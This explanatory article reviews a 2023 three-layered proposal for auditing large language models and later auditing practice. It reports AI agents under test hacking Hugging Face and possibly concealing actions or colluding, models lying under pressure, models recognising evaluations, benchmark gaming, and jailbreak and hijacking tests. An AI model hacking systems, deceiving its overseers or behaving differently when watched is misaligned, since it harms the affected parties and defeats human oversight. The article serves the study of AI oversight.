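# The three-layered approach to auditing large language models (Mökander, Schuett, Kirk and Floridi, 2023)

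## The problem the paper addressed and the claims behind its design

The three-layered approach is a plan for auditing large language models (LLMs). These are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to continue a given text, and developers can adapt them to many tasks. Auditors would examine the company that builds a model, the model before its release, and the products that others build on it. The findings from each audit would inform the other two.

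Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi proposed the three-layered approach in *Auditing large language models*. They released it as a preprint in February 2023 and published it in the journal *AI and Ethics* in May. Mökander was then finishing a doctorate at the Oxford Internet Institute under Floridi, a philosopher. Kirk worked at the same institute, and Schuett at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford. A lightly edited version of the paper is a chapter of Mökander's thesis, *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems* (2023). In letters included in the thesis, his co-authors credit him with the research question, the analysis and the first draft, and Kirk says she added technical depth to the account of model audits.

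### What an audit is, and which traditions the authors drew on

Mökander and colleagues define an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering and evaluating evidence about an entity's actions or properties and reporting the result to those concerned. The entity may be an AI system, an organisation, a process or a mixture of these. Some researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean feeding inputs to an algorithm and studying the outputs. The broader definition allows for the paper's first layer, since an inspection of a company's management would hardly count as an audit in the narrow sense.

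The paper bases its case for auditing as a way of governing AI on three ideas from earlier literature: regular procedures and transparency contribute to good governance, foresight at the design stage can prevent harm, and an auditor who is independent of the audited party will judge more objectively. It takes these ideas as premises and does not test them.

Mökander and his coauthors name three traditions as sources for their tools. IT auditors assess how a company develops software and manages quality. Computer scientists test and verify the properties of models. Product certifiers check that consumer goods are safe and legal before they are sold. The three layers closely follow these traditions, in the same order.

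Financial auditing, the best-known kind, is not on that list. It serves mainly as an analogy. Auditors could check AI systems for robustness, legal compliance and adherence to ethical principles, much as accountants check transactions for correctness, completeness and legality. Accounting firms are also one model for who might do the work. In his thesis, Mökander dates modern financial auditing to the British Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required directors to issue audited accounts to investors. He also describes a shift in the 1980s from verifying past transactions to looking for risks in a company's processes. The argument about LLMs begins with a similar contrast between compliance and risk.

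### Why language models strained earlier audits

Research on AI auditing goes back to a 2014 article by Christian Sandvig and colleagues. Most of the procedures that followed dealt with systems built for one purpose, such as sorting job applicants, ranking search results or supporting a medical diagnosis. An auditor could check whether such a system performed its task and met the rules of its sector.

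A company, which the paper calls a technology provider, first trains an LLM on text scraped from the internet. Other companies and individuals, the downstream developers, then adapt it with much smaller sets of examples or with instructions alone. The same model may be used to check spelling, write code or suggest diagnoses, and nobody can list its uses in advance. Larger models had also shown abilities that smaller ones lacked, which made performance on any particular task hard to predict. When harm occurs, it is unclear how to divide responsibility between the provider and the downstream developer.

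Mökander and colleagues argue against auditing only products, even though a product's purpose is known. They call the choice between auditing products and auditing the underlying models a false dichotomy, because model providers control some stages of a product's life and should take precautions there against reasonably foreseeable risks. This argument is convincing for risks that begin upstream, such as personal information in the training data. It does not settle the harder problem of how an auditor should judge a model whose uses are still unknown.

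For the harms that audits should look for, the authors borrowed a list from Weidinger and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. It has six areas, which the paper summarises as follows:

- Discrimination: models can perpetuate stereotypes and biases, and so represent or treat groups unfairly.
- Information hazards: models can leak private information or infer sensitive facts about people.
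- Misinformation hazards: misleading output can leave users less well informed and erode trust in shared information.
- Malicious use: people with bad intent can use models for personalised scams or large-scale fraud.
- Human–computer interaction harms: users may overestimate a model that seems human and rely on it unsafely.
- Automation and environmental harms: training and running models takes a great deal of computing power, at an environmental cost.

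The summary of the sixth area is less detailed than the original, in which Weidinger and colleagues grouped automation, access to the technology and environmental harm together. The list was still a useful starting point in 2024, when *The AI risk repository*, a review and database of AI risk classifications, adopted it as its initial framework, partly because Weidinger and colleagues' work was among the most cited in the review and its categories recurred in other classifications. By then the sixth area was called "Environmental and Socioeconomic Harms".

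### The seven claims

The authors took a series of distinctions from the auditing literature and used them to derive seven claims about what an audit of LLMs needs.

Claim 1 is that compliance audits alone are unlikely to provide adequate assurance, which means giving others justified confidence that a claim about a system or company is true. A compliance audit compares an entity with fixed standards, while a risk audit is an open-ended search for what could go wrong. In early 2023, standards for LLMs had yet to emerge, and a model used in many sectors does not fit the rules of any one of them. Standards could emerge with time, but the wide range of uses is a property of the technology. The design therefore relies on risk audits for the company and the model, and on compliance audits for products, where specific laws apply.

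Claim 2 calls for external auditors. Internal auditors, who report to the company's own board, have good access and can influence design decisions. But they may collude with the people whose work they examine, and managers can ignore advice that threatens the business. The authors expect these pressures to be strongest where capabilities rise quickly and competition is fierce, as was the case for LLM companies. In the thesis, Mökander adds that external audits also serve to hold providers accountable for irregularities. External auditors have limited access, however, because privacy and intellectual property rights protect much of what they would want to see.

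This difficulty leads to Claim 3, that providers and independent auditors need to collaborate actively. An adversarial audit is done without privileged access and aims to expose harm, whereas a collaborative audit aims to provide assurance and draws on the provider's expertise and resources. The paper cites Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) for the statement that audits work best when the two sides cooperate. The book is weak support for such a central choice, since it predates AI auditing, and Mökander elsewhere draws on it for lessons about financial audits. The practical case is stronger. *Access Denied* (2025), a study of the data that auditors of algorithms need, mentions that an investigation of Instagram's algorithms by the non-profit AlgorithmWatch ended under corporate pressure. But a company with that much power can also refuse to collaborate, and Claim 3 offers no remedy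 for that.

Under Claim 4, auditors should examine both the organisation and the technology. Governance audits cover a company's procedures, incentives and division of responsibilities, and technology audits cover the properties of a system. Some faults are visible in a finished product, but the provider decides how to source training data long before anyone builds a product.

The authors saw no great obstacle to applying existing governance audits to LLM companies, which have managers and procedures like any other company. Technology audits, however, had developed around systems with a specific function in a well-defined setting, such as analysing radiology images or detecting corporate fraud, so Claim 5 is that their methods will require significant modification for LLMs.

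Claim 6 gives model audits a key role. Earlier work had divided technology audits into three types. Functionality audits examine what a system is for. Model audits examine how it reaches its outputs, which for a neural network means its design, training data and benchmark scores. Impact audits examine its effects on people and the environment. Before release, an LLM's provider knows little about its eventual purposes or effects. At that point, an auditor can document the model's limitations so that the provider can redesign it and downstream developers can take them into account. Mökander et al. regard the model audit layer as their main addition, because audits of companies and applications already had established forms.

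In Claim 7, Mökander and colleagues argue that LLM audits need some continuous monitoring, which they place at the product level. An ex-ante audit takes place before deployment and an ex-post audit after it, either as a snapshot or as continuous monitoring. Most AI audits in 2023 were snapshots. Their reasons for continuous monitoring are that LLMs display unexpected capabilities and can in some cases keep learning. According to a footnote, however, a model no longer updates on new data once its provider has fixed it. For such models, the argument has to rest on unexpected capabilities and the variety of settings in which people use them.

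### How much an auditor may see

External auditors depend on access, so the authors specify how much access each layer requires. They use low, middle and high levels, condensed from a scale in a 2022 article by Adriano Koshiyama, Emre Kazim and Philip Treleaven.

| Layer | What auditors need | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Facilities, staff and internal documents, as well as training data, learning procedures and task objectives | Highest ("white-box") |
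| Model audit | The model and its training data, with the ability to change parameters and review task objectives | Middle |
| Application audit | The product's outputs for given inputs, in some cases input data, and public information | Lower |

*Towards algorithm auditing* (Koshiyama, Kazim and colleagues, 2024) presents a later version of the scale, with seven levels of access. At the lowest, the auditor observes a system only indirectly and works from checklists. The next five levels add, one at a time, the ability to query the model, its training input data, actual outcomes to compare with its predictions, control of its parameters, and knowledge of its training objective. The seventh level, white-box access, discloses everything, including the model's architecture. At each higher level, the auditor's findings are more detailed and accurate, and the company can conceal less.

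Koshiyama and colleagues (2024) consider white-box access more appropriate for internal auditors or in-house consultants, because it may require agreements on confidentiality, intellectual property and data sharing. Mökander and colleagues want outside auditors to have it. They acknowledge that such agreements add to the burden, but argue that a governance audit should also cover the safeguards around high-risk projects that a provider may prefer not to discuss publicly. If the 2024 recommendation reflects what companies will accept, governance audits would need the kind of access that outside auditors are least likely to get.

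The term "white-box" can mislead here, because many writers use it only for access to a model's internals, such as its parameters. *Access Denied* uses four categories of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box", the last of which covers methodology, documentation and internal evaluations. In those terms, a governance audit needs a good deal of outside-the-box access. It also involves talking to staff and visiting facilities, which go beyond that category.

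### How the authors arrived at three layers

Mökander and colleagues describe the design of LLM audits as "an art, not a science", and their appendix sets out how they went about it. They searched five databases for work on auditing AI systems, then followed citations to find procedures from companies, policymakers and industry associations. The review took in 126 documents. From these they extracted the distinctions behind the claims, and they treated every combination of the elements as a possible audit procedure. Next they compared what existing procedures could do with the problems that LLMs pose, and the gaps yielded the claims. (The appendix counts six of them, though the paper defends seven.)

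The authors then looked for the smallest set of audits that would satisfy the claims. They wanted a set that was sufficient to identify the risks, feasible in practice and worth its cost. They note that some redundancy is useful in safety engineering, but that too much overlap blurs responsibilities and uses up scarce resources. They left out governance audits of downstream developers because so many scattered actors build on LLMs that they thought these audits would be too difficult to implement. Finally, they revised the draft after more than 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, developers at leading AI laboratories and policymakers. Mökander adds that the revision included a comparison with two existing frameworks, one for AI risk management from the US standards institute NIST and one for IT governance from the professional association ISACA.

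The authors carried out no audits for the paper, so their method cannot show that the audits would find real faults or that the benefits would exceed the costs. It can support the claims that three layers meet a reasoned list of requirements and that the list draws on a broad literature. The interviews add less support than their number suggests, because the appendix does not record what the interviewees criticised or what the authors changed in response. Sufficiency is doubtful even on the paper's own terms, because the authors later concede that their blueprint does not capture every risk on Weidinger's list, such as harm from automation.

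For a doctoral thesis, Mökander spent 12 months observing the pharmaceutical company AstraZeneca, which also funded the doctorate, as it prepared for and underwent an ethics-based audit of its use of AI. That experience is relevant to how organisations cope with outside auditors, but it did not test the three-layered approach.

Mökander and colleagues leave open who should do the auditing and how to ensure that anyone acts on the results. They sketch five arrangements, ranging from an international organisation to private firms that the provider chooses and pays, but do not choose among them. They argue that the blueprint's feasibility does not depend on this choice, because any external auditor could adopt it. Yet they accept that an auditing procedure is only as good as the institution that delivers it. An auditor whose income depends on the provider's goodwill would count as external under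 Claim 2 but could still face much the same temptation to collude as an internal one.

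## Governance audits of the companies that build models

Governance audits are the first of the three layers. Mökander and colleagues want them to be obligatory for every technology provider, because how a company is organised influences what it builds and because some risks are easiest for the provider to manage. The audit combines a compliance check on whether the company's documentation is complete and transparent with an open-ended inquiry into whether its risk management is adequate.

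### The three tasks

The authors set three tasks as a minimum and expect priorities to vary by sector and country.

The auditor's first task is to review the company's governance structures, checking that model development follows best practice and that quality management can catch risks specific to LLMs. Providers have their own quality experts, but confirmation bias may keep them from seeing critical flaws, and an outsider is less likely to share their assumptions. Mökander et al. also want auditors to distinguish accountability from blame at this stage, presumably because staff who fear blame will disclose less.

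The next element is the audit trail, a chronological record of how the model's capabilities developed. It covers the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. Much of this can go into standard documents: model cards for models, datasheets for datasets and system cards for whole systems. The record lets an auditor check a system against a particular country's law, and lets the provider write licences that exclude unintended uses. Having to justify design choices in writing also makes the company spell out its trade-offs.

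The third task is to map roles and responsibilities, so that someone is accountable when a system fails. Mökander and colleagues give the example of commercial systems for classifying gender from images. Researchers found that these systems were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, and after they published this, all the providers quickly improved their systems. Mökander and colleagues infer that the cause was inadequate risk management, since the technology evidently allowed better results. The inference is reasonable, but the example is weak support for mapping responsibilities, because the companies acted after outsiders published test results, without anyone having examined how responsibilities were assigned inside them.

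### Who receives the report, and which risks the audit reaches

The full report goes to the provider's managers and directors. It lists weaknesses and may recommend changes, but the company decides whether to act. Auditors can also prepare selected evidence for law enforcers and downstream developers. Law enforcers may need proof, for example, that a provider runs a risk management system. Downstream developers need to know what a model is for, how the provider tested it and what its limitations are.

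Such reports usually remain private. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two common reasons for this: some safety information could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But Mökander and colleagues also expect governance audits to improve accountability because publicity prevents companies from covering up bad outcomes, and a report that only the company's leaders read cannot have that effect.

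Governance audits directly address malicious use, one of the six risk areas that Mökander et al. took from Weidinger et al. An auditor can examine licensing agreements and the rules on who may use a model. The audits also address some information hazards. The auditor reviews how the company sourced and labelled its training data, and whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, which limits what a model can reveal about any individual in the data. Governance audits help indirectly with discrimination, misinformation and harm from human–computer interaction, because better documentation tells others about a model's purpose and limits. Model and application audits have to address what remains of these risks.

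### Two tests of the access requirement

These tasks need the highest level of access, including to staff, facilities and internal documents. Mökander and colleagues say IT auditors routinely get such access. In 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, led two outside reviews that give an idea of how much access AI companies will allow. Neither was a full governance audit, but both depended on access that only the company could grant.

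In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let two METR staff members and a METR contractor from Redwood Research investigate. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) point out in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that this was the only external investigation, and that the incident fell outside California's reporting rules for AI developers, which cover a narrow class of critical incidents.

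OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which concerned the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration between agents, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded the subjects a governance auditor would have started with: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

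The investigation was detailed within its scope. The researchers studied about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. At first they had only about 285 transcripts, selected by OpenAI. After they noted the gap in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a much fuller set. They could request data but could not retrieve it from OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had withdrawn from its own researchers too.

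There was so much material that the investigators also had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies, but they could not rule out that the model had misled them.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information. METR reported that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. The private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. This resembles the 2023 plan in that the company received a fuller account than everyone else.

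The second review was much longer, running from mid-August to the end of October 2026. METR placed a small team, equivalent to two or three full-time staff, inside Anthropic to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic called the access "employee-like". METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this estimate highly uncertain and said it would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

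Readers can check little of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, disclose the existence of redactions, and list important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

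The two cases weaken the view that only insiders or consultants can expect such deep access. They also show that a company can give outsiders access and still control the scope of their work or the evidence they publish. The public then has to trust the auditor's judgement, which makes the auditor's independence more important.

### Can an auditor be both independent and collaborative?

Under Claim 2 the auditor must come from outside the company, and under Claim 3 the auditor and the company must work together. Mökander and colleagues combine these demands by having auditors both verify what the company says about itself and help it reduce risks and shape the design of future models. Mökander and colleagues concede that one can reasonably doubt the independence of any such auditor. One reason is that an auditor that has helped design a safeguard may later have to judge its own advice.

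In a footnote, the investigators in the OpenAI case are unusually frank about another pressure. METR's work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of the company's models, worth about $400,000 by its own estimate. The pressure they describe came mainly from the need for future access, which would remain even if someone else paid the auditor.

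METR criticised Anthropic despite collaborating with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on the same day as the longer assessment. METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact this text too. The disagreement is evidence that evaluators with close access do not always stay silent, but a single case cannot establish that an evaluator is independent in general.

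Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Compliance with those rules is fairly easy to check. Auditors' dependence on companies for continued access is harder to remove as long as companies decide who gets it. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence, because auditors would no longer need the company's permission.

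### Who should audit, and who should pay

Mökander and colleagues describe five possible arrangements, each with a precedent in another field.

| Who audits | Who pays | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| A private firm chosen by the provider | The provider | Accounting firms in financial audits |
| A government agency | Government, industry or both | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| An industry body | Member companies, through fees | The British Safety Council, on workplace health and safety |
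| A non-profit organisation | Public grants and donations | The Rainforest Alliance, on forestry |
| An international organisation | Member countries | The International Atomic Energy Agency, on nuclear medicine |

Private auditing firms face constant pressure to innovate, which is useful when the technology changes quickly. But they need good relations with providers to stay in business, which increases the risk of collusion. A government agency could make audits before release more uniform and independent, but it would cause delays and might reduce innovation. Other countries might also reject a national agency's judgement.

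"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" says less about the remaining three. An industry body funded by its members' fees would seem to share some of the private firm's problem, though no single company could fire it. An international organisation might have wider legitimacy, but governments would first have to create one or give the task to an existing one.

METR's work most closely resembles the non-profit arrangement. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot exercise behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally. Anthropic has also engaged the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, so a company can use more than one arrangement.

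Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues give a more detailed plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). They favour private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, supervised by an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. The new body would be a non-profit, but the government would give final approval to its standards. It could revoke auditors' accreditation.

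To protect independence, Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when they move between industry and audit work. They also propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They treat the "auditee pays" model as a risk in its own right and call for urgent work on alternatives that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine. This goes further than the 2023 paper's warning about collusion. Three of the Brundage group work at METR, which has a stake in how the audit market develops.

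Brundage and colleagues also propose four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they deserve. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon, which requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

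The access levels in the 2023 paper describe what an auditor may see, whereas the assurance levels also cover how much the auditor must take on trust. For example, OpenAI attested that the transcripts it supplied were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign to the contrary. They had abundant material but still relied on the company's word about where it came from.

### What companies had promised by the end of 2025

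An obvious starting point for a governance audit is the company's safety framework, the policy that explains how it will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable by the industry's own standards.

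Commitments to outside review were sparse:

- On outside verification of security measures, only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process, and each scored 25%.
- On outside verification of safeguards against misuse, OpenAI and G42, a technology company based in Abu Dhabi, also scored 25%, but both left the review to their own discretion.
- All twelve scored zero on a commitment not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators.

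Internal checks were little better, since seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The scores are for documents that companies have since begun to revise, and Anthropic issued a new version of its policy in February 2026. The scorers work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework. Two of them also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so the two works are not fully independent support for audits.

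A more basic limit is that Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company had promised a procedure, and could not tell whether the procedure would work. They note that a company could score well by committing to third-party audits and then pick auditors who lack expertise or independence. It could also define a danger threshold but set it too high to be useful. And a company may not do what it promised. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results, but it released its model Grok 4 without a model card.

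A governance audit could show whether a company keeps its promises, because the auditor can read internal records and question staff. It is less able to show that the promises are sufficient, since a company may follow every step of a well-documented procedure and still release a harmful model. Mökander and colleagues describe governance audits as process-oriented and leave performance to model and application audits.

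### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. According to Anthropic, one of the signatories, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

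Auditors may therefore start work a month before common standards exist for the controls they would examine. They could do an open-ended risk audit in the meantime, but a compliance audit would need other criteria, such as each company's own policies. The phrase "auditors or evaluators" is also broad. An evaluator might test one model through its outputs, while a governance auditor would need to see how the company makes decisions. In Anthropic's summary, the pledge does not specify how much access the outsiders will get or who will read their findings.

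When a company hires its own auditors, the arrangement is close to the first of the five, in which Mökander and colleagues see a risk of collusion. Without an accreditation programme, each company also judges for itself who is competent to audit it. Brundage and colleagues had recommended such a programme, with tiered certificates and real accountability.

Accreditation would also need an agreed body of knowledge to test auditors on. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that one exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra was one of the METR investigators at OpenAI but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. The essay argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies do not make standardised safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system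 might try to undermine human control. Auditors can still do much of a governance audit without such methods, since they can check records and lines of responsibility. The objection is stronger against verdicts on whether a company's safeguards are adequate, because those depend on what tests can reveal about the model.

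## Model audits before release

The model audit is the main addition that Mökander and colleagues made to existing practice. It takes place after an LLM's initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product. AI companies already tested their own models in 2023, though not always systematically or openly, and Mökander and colleagues wanted to add structure and independence.

The findings can guide redesign and inform downstream developers. They can also help the provider restrict access to dangerous capabilities or write licences that rule out unsuitable uses.

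### Testing a model that has no fixed use

One way to assess a general model is to examine properties that do not depend on its use, such as whether the training data are complete and consistent. This is expensive and technically difficult for very large datasets. The other way is to test the model on many possible uses, link the results to particular characteristics and combine them into a weighted total. Mökander and colleagues expect the second approach to work better for assessing performance, but they do not say how to choose the weights. A model that writes good code and gives poor medical advice could get a high or a low total, depending on which use has more weight.

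They recommend that auditors test characteristics that meet three criteria:

- Socially and ethically relevant: the characteristic has a direct link to the risks of LLMs.
- Predictably transferable: it affects the products that developers build on the model.
- Meaningfully operationalisable: auditors can assess it with the tools they have.

The last criterion excludes much, including most judgements about discrimination, which depend on context. Transferability is the hardest criterion to establish because it requires evidence that a result before release predicts something about later use, and the paper sets no standard for that evidence.

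### Four characteristics and their tests

The paper gives four examples of what to test: performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. Its benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) are now outdated, but their weaknesses are still instructive.

Performance is how well a model does on various tasks. The GLUE benchmark combined results from several language tasks into one score, which auditors could compare with a human baseline. It covered a narrow set of abilities, and models soon matched non-expert humans, so the scores did little to distinguish between them. Mökander and colleagues therefore recommended using many benchmarks, including harder ones such as SuperGLUE and BIG-bench. Harder benchmarks can still leave abilities untested. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. Its questions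 use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

Robustness is how well a model copes with unexpected prompts and unusual cases. AdvGLUE tested it by altering GLUE questions with typos, paraphrases, irrelevant sentences and other disturbances. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks like this one measure anything beyond general ability. They gave each chat model a capability score, using the weighted combination of its results on twelve ordinary benchmarks that best separated the models. They then calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability and safety scores.

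AdvGLUE scores had a 65.5% correlation with capability, close to the 67.5% average correlation between ordinary benchmarks. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, had a negative correlation with capability of 28% to 43%. A good AdvGLUE result was therefore poor evidence that a model would resist jailbreaks.

An audit of information security assesses how difficult it is to extract training data from a model. A metric called exposure estimates how far the model has memorised rare or unique sequences, such as someone's social security number. The auditor needs both the model and its training data to use it. Exposure does not cover sensitive facts that a model correctly infers about a user without having memorised them. The paper leaves these to application audits.

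### TruthfulQA

The paper's test for truthfulness was *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark of 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and politics. The questions target false statements that models learn because people often write them. For example, the largest GPT-3 model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was seven years of bad luck. Lin and her colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer wrongly, then removed those that this model consistently got right, which left 437. They wrote the other 380 without this check.

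The result is a single percentage. In the original tests, the best model gave true answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse than smaller ones, probably because they had learned common misconceptions more thoroughly.

"No comment" counts as a truthful answer, so a model that gave it every time would score 100%. Lin and colleagues therefore also measured whether answers were informative. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the human's. Mökander and colleagues define truthfulness as the extent to which a model can distinguish the real world from possible worlds. A model that always answers "No comment" does not show this ability, so the percentage of truthful answers does not measure truthfulness as they define it.

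A high score also doesn't show that a model is truthful in a specialised field, such as drug interactions or contract law. The paper calls the 38 categories "application domains", but they include proverbs and fairy tales, and they consist of short general-knowledge questions with a median length of nine words. Lin and colleagues gave this warning about specialised fields themselves, and the 2023 paper repeats it. The average also hides how serious the worst falsehoods are, which Mökander and his co-authors wanted auditors to consider.

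*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) later showed that a simple decision tree could also score 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA without seeing the questions. In response, the benchmark's creators released a version with only two answer options, described in *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa*. Models performed similarly on both versions, which suggests that they had not relied much on such tricks.

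By then the most capable models often had the highest scores, and Ren, Basart and colleagues had found a correlation of 81.2% between TruthfulQA scores and general capability. The benchmark's creators replied that it requires both knowledge and an inclination to tell the truth. If every company trained its models well for truthfulness, most of the remaining differences in scores would come from knowledge. This defence is reasonable, but the benchmark would then no longer help an auditor tell which model is more inclined to be truthful.

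*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured accuracy and honesty separately. Larger models were more accurate on its test but not more honest, and many leading models lied under pressure. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) dropped truthfulness but kept the other three characteristics as examples.

### What companies test in 2026

Pre-release evaluations now focus on dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers similar categories. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed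 to develop a new one. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 also reported how the model behaved as an agent, including whether outsiders could hijack it with malicious instructions.

The 2023 benchmarks gave each model a percentage, whereas many of these evaluations test whether a model has crossed a threshold of danger. These evaluations are more clearly linked to serious harm, but the thresholds are difficult to turn into tests. Anthropic called its judgement about new weapons somewhat uncertain.

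Providers do most of this testing themselves. METR (2026), an outside evaluator, reports that for its summary on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee, and ten business days of access to the model through an API, which lets outside software send it queries. METR ran only a few tests of its own, to complement the company's information. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, and METR approved the final text.

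An API does not give model auditors the access to parameters and training data that the 2023 paper recommends. However, METR received internal information that the paper reserves for governance audits. It both tested the model and reviewed the company's evidence.

### Reviewing the training data

Mökander and colleagues also want model auditors to review training data, because gaps and biases in the data can make a model perform badly for some groups. They list tools for this. Data statements describe where a dataset came from, the data representativeness criterion estimates how representative it is, and the Text Characterisation Toolkit analyses how its properties affect a model's behaviour. An unbiased dataset may be impossible, but a description of how a company assembled its data can help auditors decide which biases to look for.

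According to a footnote in the paper, biased training data can sometimes help a model recognise bias, and training with human feedback can then steer the model away from it. An auditor can therefore use the data to decide what to test, but still has to test the model's behaviour.

### Do the tests measure the right thing?

Mökander and colleagues recognise that their model audits depend on construct validity, the extent to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. Fairness, for example, is hard to test because it has more than one definition. Demographic parity requires the same average outcome for different groups, while counterfactual fairness requires that a person receive the same decision they would have received in a different group. They describe these definitions as mutually exclusive, so an auditor has to choose between them on moral grounds, because measurement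 cannot settle the choice.

A successful test is also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. TruthfulQA's creators accept that companies may have used their benchmark, or questions inspired by it, as a target in training.

Bean and colleagues found that these problems are common when they examined 445 LLM benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 with 29 expert reviewers. Only 53.4% of the articles presented evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Even so, researchers mostly report benchmark scores as if they were the capability itself, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). Models in 2026 also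 often recognise that they are being evaluated, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses this problem.

Mökander and his colleagues give a pragmatist reply. Philosophers disagree about whether truth is objective or depends on convention, but courts settle disputes about truth and falsehood every day without resolving that question. The paper argues that auditors should likewise improve their imperfect measures and judge them by how well they work in practice.

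This is a good argument against postponing audits until perfect measures exist. But the comparison with courts is limited, because a court examines the facts of one case, while a model auditor has to generalise from test questions to uses nobody has yet specified. By the pragmatist standard, a benchmark is useful if it predicts what happens in those uses, and many benchmarks come without evidence that they do.

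### An experiment on access, data and computing power

The 2023 paper assigns one level of access to all model audits. In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how much access actually helps, compared with more data or more computing power. They simulated the auditor with a probe, a small neural network that learns to perform an audit task from labelled examples. They then varied three things:

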